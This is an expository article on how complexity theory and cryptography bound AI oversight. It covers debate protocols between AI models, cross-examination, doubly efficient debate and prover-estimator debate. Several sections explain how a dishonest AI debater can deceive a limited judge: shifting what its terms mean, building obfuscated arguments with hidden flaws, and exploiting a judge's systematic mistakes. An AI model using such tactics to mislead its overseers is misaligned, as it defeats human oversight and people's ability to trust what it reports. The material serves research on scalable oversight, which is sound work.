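# Complexity theory and cryptography on the limits of AI oversight and interpretability

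## The computer science needed to read these results

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and deciding whether to rely on it. The checker may be a person, a team or a smaller, better understood model. In the cases that worry researchers, the checker has less time, skill or computing power than the system it must check. For example, a reviewer with one afternoon cannot read a million lines of code that a model wrote overnight. An engineer who has every weight of a trained network cannot run the network on every possible input.

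Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time, memory and randomness a problem requires, has studied this imbalance for decades. Some of its theorems describe when a weak party can check the claims of a stronger one. Others identify questions that are infeasible to answer even for someone who can read the whole machine. Researchers have applied both kinds of theorem to debates between AI models, to the verification and explanation of neural networks, and to undetectable tampering. Most of the hardness theorems concern the worst case, meaning the hardest network or input that anyone could construct. Ordinary training does not aim to produce such cases, so it is unclear how far these theorems apply to the models people use.

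Complexity theory grew out of mathematical logic. In the 1930s Gödel, Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recounts that Gödel raised a narrower question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how fast a machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying all 2ⁿ strings of bits would work in principle, but for n = 1000 the universe would run down before the search finished. NP-completeness and public-key cryptography date from the 1970s. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, the model behind most theoretical work on debate between AIs.

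### Complexity classes

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about infinitely many possible inputs, such as "do these two numbers share a factor?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard definition of an algorithm's running time as the maximum number of steps it takes over all inputs of size n, where n is the length of the input as written. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if that maximum grows no faster than a polynomial such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Euclid's method for finding a common factor is efficient, since the number of divisions it needs is proportional to the number of digits. Factoring a single number by trying every smaller number as a divisor is inefficient, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of steps.

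The dividing line is crude. Aaronson concedes that in practice an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Theorists keep the line because it has often matched practical experience, and because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm remains efficient.

A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within a given limit on resources such as time or memory. To illustrate the main classes, let φ be the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", where each of a, b and c is either 1 (true) or 0 (false).

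| Class | A question of that kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | Does a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 make φ true? | Yes |
| NP | Does at least one assignment make φ true? | Yes, the one above |
| coNP | Does every assignment make φ true? | No: a = b = 0 fails |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Is there a choice of b and c that makes φ true whatever a is? | Yes: b = c = 1 |
| PSPACE | One player sets b, an opponent sets a, the first player sets c. Can the first player always make φ true? | Yes |
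| #P | How many of the eight assignments make φ true? | Four |
| NEXP | A short program prints any clause, on request, of a formula with 2⁶⁰ clauses. Does some assignment satisfy them all? | Depends on the program |

With three variables, all but the last of these are trivial. With 300, there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, so the differences between the rows matter.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. In NP, every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, the satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether a logical formula can be made true, and the certificate is an assignment of values to its variables that makes it true. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a certificate. Whether a network behaves acceptably on every input is a coNP-type question, because a single bad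 input is enough to show that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a short certificate that would always confirm a "yes".

Questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy have the form "is there an x such that for all y", or the same with the quantifiers swapped. They are harder because even when the right x is given, checking it is still a coNP question. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory, and its typical problems are games in which two players alternate for many moves. #P is the class of counting problems. Finding the exact probability that a random input makes a system fail requires such a count. NEXP is NP scaled up exponentially, so the certificate may be too long to write down.

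P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside the second level, and PSPACE and NEXP are larger still. Theorists have proved that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. Nearly all of them believe that P is strictly smaller than NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, up one percentage point after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warned that a solution would endanger bank transactions and nuclear secrets, but this applies only to a proof that P equals NP, which could break most encryption if it came with a practical algorithm.

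### Reductions and complete problems

Computer scientists usually prove a problem hard by reduction rather than by examining every algorithm that might solve it. A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Beginners often get the direction wrong. To prove a new problem hard, one translates an old, hard problem into the new one (Price, 2020, *Complexity Theory*, lecture slides). Anyone who could solve the new problem could then solve the old one too.

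Price's examples include a translation from satisfiability to a question about graphs, which are dots with lines between them. The graph has one dot for each literal (a variable or its negation) in each clause. Lines join dots that belong to the same clause and dots that contradict each other, such as a and not-a. The question is whether the graph has a set of dots, as many as the formula has clauses, with no lines between them. Such a set must contain exactly one literal from each clause and no two that conflict, so making its literals true satisfies the formula. In φ, the dots for a (first clause) and c (second clause) form such a set, and a = c = 1 does make φ true. The translation is fast, so a fast algorithm for the graph question would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

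A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in the class. SAT is NP-complete. Deciding whether a formula holds under every assignment is coNP-complete, and the game version, in which players alternate, is PSPACE-complete.

Hardness results about neural networks are proved the same way, usually for ReLU networks. A ReLU network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a unit can compute "and" as max(0, x + y − 1). "Or" and "not" can be built from similar units, so a network can imitate any Boolean circuit (an arrangement of logic gates).

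### Worst case and average case

The network that comes out of a reduction encodes a formula. The reduction proves that no efficient method handles all networks (assuming P ≠ NP), but an efficient method may still exist for the networks that training produces. This gap arises because running time is defined as the maximum over all inputs of a given length. When theorists say that a problem requires n² steps, they mean that "for any algorithm there is an input of length n" on which it takes that many steps (from the textbook chapter *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes*). One such input at each length is enough, and the inputs may differ from one algorithm to the next.

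Instances of the same NP-complete problem can differ greatly in difficulty, as satisfiability (SAT) shows. Suppose a formula has a million variables and three million clauses, and each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Simple algorithms that set one variable at a time, with a little care about which to set next, find a satisfying assignment for nearly all such formulas in seconds. Another formula might describe a multiplication circuit whose output is fixed to the product of two secret thousand-digit primes. The primes supply a satisfying assignment, but finding one amounts to factoring the product, which no published method can do on existing computers. The theorem that SAT is NP-complete does not distinguish between these two formulas.

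The factoring formula is also easy to make, which matters for oversight. Whoever chose the primes did one multiplication and already knows the answer, while everyone else has to search for it. Hard instances may therefore be easy for an adversary to make, even if they rarely arise naturally.

A problem is hard on average under a given probability distribution over its inputs if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the inputs drawn from that distribution. *Average-case complexity*, a post on the blog In Theory, describes a complete problem for this setting called BH, which asks whether a given machine has an accepting computation within a given time. An algorithm that does well on average on uniformly random instances of BH would yield one that does well on average for any NP problem under any efficiently computable distribution. Nobody has shown that worst-case hardness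 in NP implies average-case hardness, so P could differ from NP even if every instance that comes up in practice is easy.

Applying average-case theory to AI requires specifying a distribution, which for trained networks means describing which weights gradient descent tends to reach on real data. No theorem yet does this for a large language model. A hardness theorem about all networks is therefore compatible with successful checks on a dozen trained ones.

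### Judges, provers and oracles

NP can be defined by an exchange of one message, in which a strong party sends a certificate and a weak party checks it. Interactive proofs allow many messages and let the weak party make random choices. The weak party, called the verifier or judge, runs in polynomial time. The strong party, called the prover, may have unlimited computing power, and the judge has no reason to trust it. In the application to AI, the judge is a human or a smaller model, and the prover is the system under review.

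Such a protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the judge to accept it with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, any prover has only a small probability of getting the judge to accept it, whatever strategy it uses. Typical definitions require the judge to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The exact figures matter little, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict reduces the error exponentially.

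Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. There is no obvious short proof of such a claim, but a judge can test it by secretly picking one of the graphs at random, scrambling its labels, and asking the prover which graph it was. If the graphs really differ, a strong enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy carries no information about the judge's choice, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in twenty rounds in a row is less than one in a million. The judge doesn't need to know how to compare graphs or trust the prover, but it must make its random choices where the prover cannot see them.

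Soundness covers every possible prover, so the guarantee does not depend on knowing an AI's goals or how it reasons. Completeness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it may require an honest prover with far more computing power than any real system has.

We can ask a person many oversight questions that we cannot write out as a circuit, such as whether a summary is fair or whether a plan is acceptable to the people it affects. Theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that any party may query and that answers in one step. A judge with this oracle can ask a polynomial number of questions, such as "is this paragraph misleading?", and combine the answers. Some famous proofs do not carry over to this model because they require looking inside the box. A theorem that holds whatever oracle all the parties share is said to relativise. The model also idealises people,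 because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, while human judges get tired and can be misled by the way a question is worded.

### Cryptographic notions

Cryptography relies on average-case hardness, because a code that is hard to break only on rare inputs is useless. Its basic object is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on a random input. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Grade-school multiplication of n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, while the fastest factoring method Aaronson cited in 2011 takes roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps.

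A digital signature scheme uses a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature for a new message. So a program can contain a complete test for valid signatures without helping its reader produce one.

Two distributions X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test A outputs 1 with almost the same probability on both, meaning that the difference |Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1]| shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The distributions themselves may still be entirely different. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one, although the generator can output only a tiny fraction of all strings of that length.

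Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible. The definition theorists use most requires that the obfuscated forms of any two programs of equal size that compute the same function be computationally indistinguishable. A reader with the full obfuscated code therefore cannot feasibly tell which of the two programs it came from.

Many of the newer hardness assumptions are about lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a set of basis vectors. Finding the point nearest the origin, other than the origin itself, is easy in two dimensions, but no known algorithm does it efficiently in several hundred dimensions when the given basis vectors are long and nearly parallel. Lattices are also one of the few settings where theorists can connect average-case hardness to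 worst-case hardness. For certain lattice problems, a method that solves random instances would also solve the hardest instances of a related problem.

### What it means to rest on an assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions or pseudorandom generators exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but it is not known whether P ≠ NP implies that they exist. Theorems that use them therefore have the form "if A is hard, then B is impossible", and the proof is a reduction that turns any method for achieving B into an algorithm for A. If A turns out to be easy, the theorem remains true but no longer shows that B is impossible. This is a current risk. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency on recent discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use.

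The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which complexity theorists had assumed for years, held that 3-SAT, satisfiability with three literals per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it with a deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core of it without human input. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a false premise. The refutation doesn't affect results that assume only P ≠ NP, because a running time can be well below exponential and still exceed every polynomial.

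There was no practical effect, at least for the corresponding algorithm that OpenAI announced at the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that a computer could store. Complexity theorems describe growth as n tends to infinity, but a trained network has a fixed size.

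## Debate between AIs with unlimited computing power

A judge who questions a single AI has to find its mistakes unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second AI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The paper proposed debate as a training method. The debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, and once trained they can answer questions without a debate.

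Their theorem concerns an idealised game in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. For every problem in PSPACE, some such judge always reaches the right verdict after a debate of polynomial length. A judge that checks one AI's answer, with no opponent to criticise it, can handle only problems in NP.

### The theorem and its proof

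The proof treats a debate as a quantified formula, "there is an x₀ such that for all x₁ there is an x₂ ...", followed by a condition H that the judge can check in polynomial time. Alice claims the formula is true and Bob claims it is false. Alice picks a value for each "there is" variable and Bob picks one for each "for all" variable. They pick in the order of the formula, and each sees all earlier choices. The judge then checks H, and Alice wins if it holds. By the meaning of the quantifiers, Alice can win whatever Bob picks if the formula is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice picks if it is false.

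For example, in "there is x such that for all y, (x or y) and (x or not-y)", Alice wins by setting x = 1, which makes both brackets true whatever Bob replies. If she set x = 0, Bob could win with either value, since y = 0 makes the first bracket false and y = 1 the second. The claim "there is x such that for all y, x equals y" is false, and Bob wins by picking the value Alice didn't. Reversing the order of play gives "for all y there is x such that x equals y", which is true, and Alice wins by copying Bob.

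With no moves, the judge alone can decide the problems in P. With one move by Alice, it can decide the problems in NP, because her move serves as the certificate. A reply from Bob extends this to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each further move adds a level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide the problems in PSPACE.

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) uses repeated halving to show that every PSPACE problem translates into such a formula. A machine with m bits of memory has about 2ᵐ possible states, so if it ever accepts its input, it does so within about 2ᵐ steps. Suppose Alice claims that it accepts and writes down the machine's state at the halfway point, which takes about m bits. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation she describes is wrong, and Bob says which half he disputes.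 Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

Counting primes works the same way, as Irving and colleagues point out. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to split the total, so she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the upper half, which really contains two. Alice assigns one prime to 9–12 and two to 13–16, and Bob disputes 13–16. She assigns one to 13–14 and one to 15–16, and Bob disputes 15–16. She then says that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. Counting the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ would take 300 rounds, but the judge would still only have to check additions and test one number.

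Debate in this form can only solve problems in PSPACE. A machine can work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, using only enough memory for the current branch.

The mathematics was decades old in 2018. Chandra and colleagues had already shown that "alternating" machines, which branch on both "there is" and "for all", can decide in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE. Theorists had also studied competing provers. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Feige and Kilian (1997) with proving that two such provers can settle any problem solvable in exponential time. In their game, the judge may hide its messages to one prover from the other. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to propose training AI systems on a game of this kind.

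### Cross-examination

The halving argument requires Alice to write down the machine's entire memory. If the memory is exponentially large, she can only describe it, and a dishonest Alice can interpret her description one way when Bob disputes the first half and another way when he disputes the second.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, describes the same trick in debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned the increase in displacement, but the ice and the air together when the opponent questioned the spill.

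Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no record of what happened later, so it has to say what "the iceberg" means without information about which meaning will later help its case.

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical power of debate to NEXP, because it can test a debater's claim about an object far too long to write down. In the earlier example of a NEXP question, a short program prints any of a formula's 2⁶⁰ clauses on request. Suppose each clause has three literals, and Alice claims that some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Nobody could read that assignment in full, but Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice for the value of any one variable. Each copy sees only its own question, so its answer cannot depend on which clause Bob is attacking. Unless the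 copies answer at random, their answers therefore define a single fixed assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment breaks at least one clause. Bob names that clause, the judge runs the program to print it, and the copies' answers for its three variables show that it fails. If the copies do answer at random, Bob can repeat a question until two of them contradict each other.

The method may be hard to use in training. A dishonest debater does best when its own copies all give the same answers but its opponent cannot predict them, and the opponent may be another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues thought that this game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle. The UK's AI Security Institute lists as an open problem how to add counterarguments and cross-examination to newer debate protocols without losing those protocols' advantages.

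### Claims that depend on human judgement

Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that interactive proofs (IP) with a single untrusted prover already reach PSPACE, so a second AI can look unnecessary. The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "a and b" with the product ab and "not-a" with 1 − a. The formula then has a value at a = 17 as well as at 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if the prover misreports one, the judge will probably notice by checking a random point.

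This does not work if the claim depends on an oracle, such as a person's opinion of a paragraph. A computer stores a paragraph as zeros and ones, so there is no paragraph with a first bit of 17 for the person to judge.

No other one-prover method can fill the gap in general. Suppose a prover claims that a certain person would approve of all 2ⁿ outputs a system could produce, and some protocol lets an honest prover convince the judge when this is true. The judge has time to ask the person about only a polynomial number of outputs, so it almost never asks about at least one of them. If the person would reject that output and no other, a dishonest prover can send the same messages an honest one would send if the claim were true, and the judge will almost certainly accept the false claim. In a debate, Bob names the bad output and the judge asks the person about it.

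*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that, for almost all oracles, a single prover cannot handle every problem in coNP, let alone PSPACE. IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativise. The debate theorem still relativises because the judge checks H only on the actual values that Alice and Bob chose. The proof stays the same if H includes questions to a person.

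*Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, traces relativisation in complexity theory to a 1975 paper by Baker, Gill and Solovay, who constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. A proof that relativises therefore cannot settle P versus NP, so complexity theorists came to see relativising methods as limited, but for human oversight it is an advantage that a proof relativises.

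As a rule of thumb, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. The team reasons that human judges behave like oracles. The rule would exclude Feige and Kilian's game with hidden messages, because *RG*, an entry in a catalogue of complexity classes, gives the game's equality with exponential time only for the case without oracles. The team allows exceptions when a judge stronger than a human is available. For example, methods that do not relativise may still be useful if a program can check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. The team also doesn't regard the condition as sufficient, because an oracle shared by all parties models the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI debaters.

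### How much the judge has to read

A judge that runs in polynomial time might still have to read far more than a person could. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines debate query complexity as the number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict under optimal play. The transcript can be much longer than this.

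Suppose the judge's checking procedure is a Boolean circuit with m gates. At the end of the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, although it involves no copies of a debater, because Alice can write everything down. For a question of length n, a polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of size polynomial in n, so the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any problem in PSPACE.

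The converse is nearly true. A judge that reads a·log₂ n bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than nᵃ different positions, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything it might do. It follows that O(log n) queries suffice for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge also receives a helper string of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length and here contains the table.

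If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least about log₂ n queries. Random choices hardly reduce this number, since a judge that errs with probability at most 1/3 still needs at least log₂ n − 3. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take, for each position i, two questions that differ only at bit i and have opposite answers. Each debater plays the honest strategy for the question on which that debater is right, which produces one transcript that fits both questions. A judge that does not read bit i must give both questions the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. A judge that makes fewer than log₂ n − 3 queries misses bit i in at least 7/8 of the pairs, so it is wrong at least 7/16 of the time, which is more than the allowed 1/3.

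*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) shows that a judge who makes O(log n) coin flips and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is compatible with the 2026 result, although it looks better, because the 1995 paper does not count the bits of the question, and the 2026 lower bound comes entirely from those bits. The 1995 debaters also have to write in a code built from polynomials, so the difficulty with human judgement applies here too.

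The number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs depends on the judge's circuit, and is 43 for a circuit with 10¹² gates. They say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is log₂ of a million, which is the lower bound. Forty-three is still very few, but each query reads one bit, which is not the same as getting a decision from a person. If one of the gates stands for a question to a person, checking it means reading the whole question, which could be long. The paper leaves open how much work such questions would take.

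### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and do not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. One reason is that the theorem assumes optimal play, which no real debater achieves. In the 300-round debate about primes, a lying Alice needs only one of the two halves to be false at each split. If Bob disputes the true half, she can be honest from then on and win. If Bob picked the false half 99% of the time, he would win only about 5% of these debates. Irving and colleagues also describe a possible training cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They knew of no theory that guarantees that training converges.

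The judge must also be right about the small steps, and high average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that one particular composite number is prime. Alice can overstate the count of primes by one and, at every split, put the extra prime in the half that contains this number. An honest Bob disputes that half each time, until only this number is left and the judge sides with Alice. A single mistake among 2³⁰⁰ numbers lets Alice win, because she chooses where the debate ends. People make such mistakes systematically. Irving and colleagues cite research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, and suggest training judges or taking a majority vote among them as possible remedies.

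Many questions are also harder to divide into parts than counting problems. The number of primes in a range is the sum of the counts for its two halves, but there may be no comparable rule for combining several pieces of weak evidence about whether a plan is wise. Random processes create another problem. When Alice reports the result of a noisy simulation, she can choose noise that looks plausible at every step but leads to an extremely unlikely result, and Bob will find no single step to dispute. The theorem still applies if the question specifies the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues thought practical debaters probably could not learn the resulting protocol.

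In the formal game, a false claim always has a winning reply. For debates in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues conjectured that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but treated this as an empirical question. In early free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues ran between people, dishonest debaters often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the truth.

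Even when a refutation exists, the honest debater has to find it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the original framework assumes the honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. In the debate about primes, Bob may know that Alice's total is wrong but be unable to tell which half contains the error unless he can count the primes himself. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can locate.

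## Debate between AIs with limited computing power

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics puzzles in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who could follow an argument but not solve the puzzles, so they picked people who passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They changed the rules when dishonest debaters found a trick that worked. For example, to stop debaters from dodging questions, they made each side state definite claims and then narrowed the debate to one of them. But they found no rule that stopped dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments, which are long and plausible but contain a false step that neither side can locate.

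### Obfuscated arguments

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none from X upwards. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell could factor the number by repeating the step on smaller and smaller ranges.

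Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They also gave a method that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false, and if A is false, the "if" statement is true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false premise as true. The debater then defends each assertion the same way with new statements, producing four assertions, exactly one of them false. After twenty rounds there are about a million assertions, and checking one at random finds the false one about once in a million tries.

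Debaters can do the same thing informally by choosing subclaims that sound relevant and that they cannot easily settle. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. A judge can't just reject long arguments, because the honest ones were long too. They wrote out two honest arguments as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims were at most a few percentage points apart, so the judge often had to be 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

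If Bob's computing power is limited, he can only guess which part of an obfuscated argument to dispute, so the PSPACE theorem no longer applies. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random choices when checking the certificate. In practice, these are conclusions whose supporting arguments are short enough for a debater to write out in full. The original hope was that the judge could check a small part of a huge argument and trust the rest.

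They expected debate to remain reliable when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or when it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols build on one of these two cases.

### Doubly efficient debate

Suppose a question can be settled by a computation of T steps, some of which involve asking a person. In the 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes down the result of every step and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. This resembles the gate-by-gate protocol described earlier, but the aim here is to limit the debaters' work. Bob can find an error by redoing the computation, which takes him on the order of T log T steps even if Alice has unlimited computing power. Alice can't obfuscate, because each step is simple enough to check on its own. The judge asks a person a fixed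 number of questions, however large T is.

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers "yes" to each question with some probability. Alice now states the probability that each step gives a 1. A fresh copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part. The step's result is 1 if the remaining fraction is no greater than Alice's stated probability. This fraction is random if either number is truly random, so Alice can no longer pick random outcomes that suit her when she reports a simulation.

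Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and says that three quarters of human raters would agree the flaw is clear. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters many times, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

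Sampling cannot reveal very small errors, which may add up over a long computation. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if 10,000 separate judgements are all "yes", and each is certain to be. If Alice reports each as 99.99% likely, the chance that all are "yes" drops to 37%. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. In this example K must be more than 6,000. If the plan instead needed only a majority of the judgements, and each was "yes" two thirds of the time, K would be about 6.

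The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol is useful only when K is small. Even with K = 1, the proof's constants are so large that the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The theorem guarantees that this number does not grow with T, but it does not guarantee that the number is small enough to be practical.

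The protocol also covers fewer questions than the original theorem. It applies only when a person with enough time could settle the question by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. The judge doesn't have to read this argument, but Alice has to write it and Bob has to check it. If the question is whether a large program works, Alice must explain every part of it in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Writing such an argument may be impossible when it depends on things a model has learned from patterns in large amounts of data. Similarly, an expert can be right to trust an intuition without being able to explain it in steps a layperson could check.

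### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single branch of a large argument, but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses which subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can settle.

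Alice gains points by correctly predicting whether Bob's probability estimate for a claim is too high or too low. His later estimates for the supporting subclaims imply a new probability for the claim, which is compared with his original estimate. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the judge's answer instead. Bob loses as many points as Alice gains.

Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Neither debater knows which claim is false, so Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says Bob's estimate for it is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, because she can't tell Bob's estimates from the truth.

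If Alice is honest and knows the answers, she can always pick the subclaim on which Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth and correctly say whether it is too high or too low. A lying Bob must either keep lying until the judge contradicts him, or move towards the truth and contradict his earlier estimates. Later rounds have higher stakes, so Alice's gain from this contradiction outweighs her earlier losses.

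Bob could escape this if a large error about a claim could turn into tiny errors about its subclaims. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all 100 of its subclaims are, and all of them are true. Bob says that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, although he is completely wrong about the claim. To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In this example, ρ is 100.

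The first version of the proof contained an error because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it. The corrected proof in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that an honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument of depth d (the number of times the debaters split a claim) earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. If Alice sometimes lies, Bob can reduce her average roughly in proportion to how often she lies, without using much more computing power than she does. This holds even if her argument is unstable, but an honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose while defending a true claim.

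This guarantee is weaker than the original one in several respects:

- It is an average over some distribution of questions. A successfully trained Alice answers nearly all of them correctly, but the outcome of a particular debate may be wrong.
- It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. Bob's reply depends on how Alice plays, so developers would have to retrain him several times for each change to her.
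- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it.
- Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Alice can therefore split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

The guarantee also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving agreed that if Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob could not defend against.

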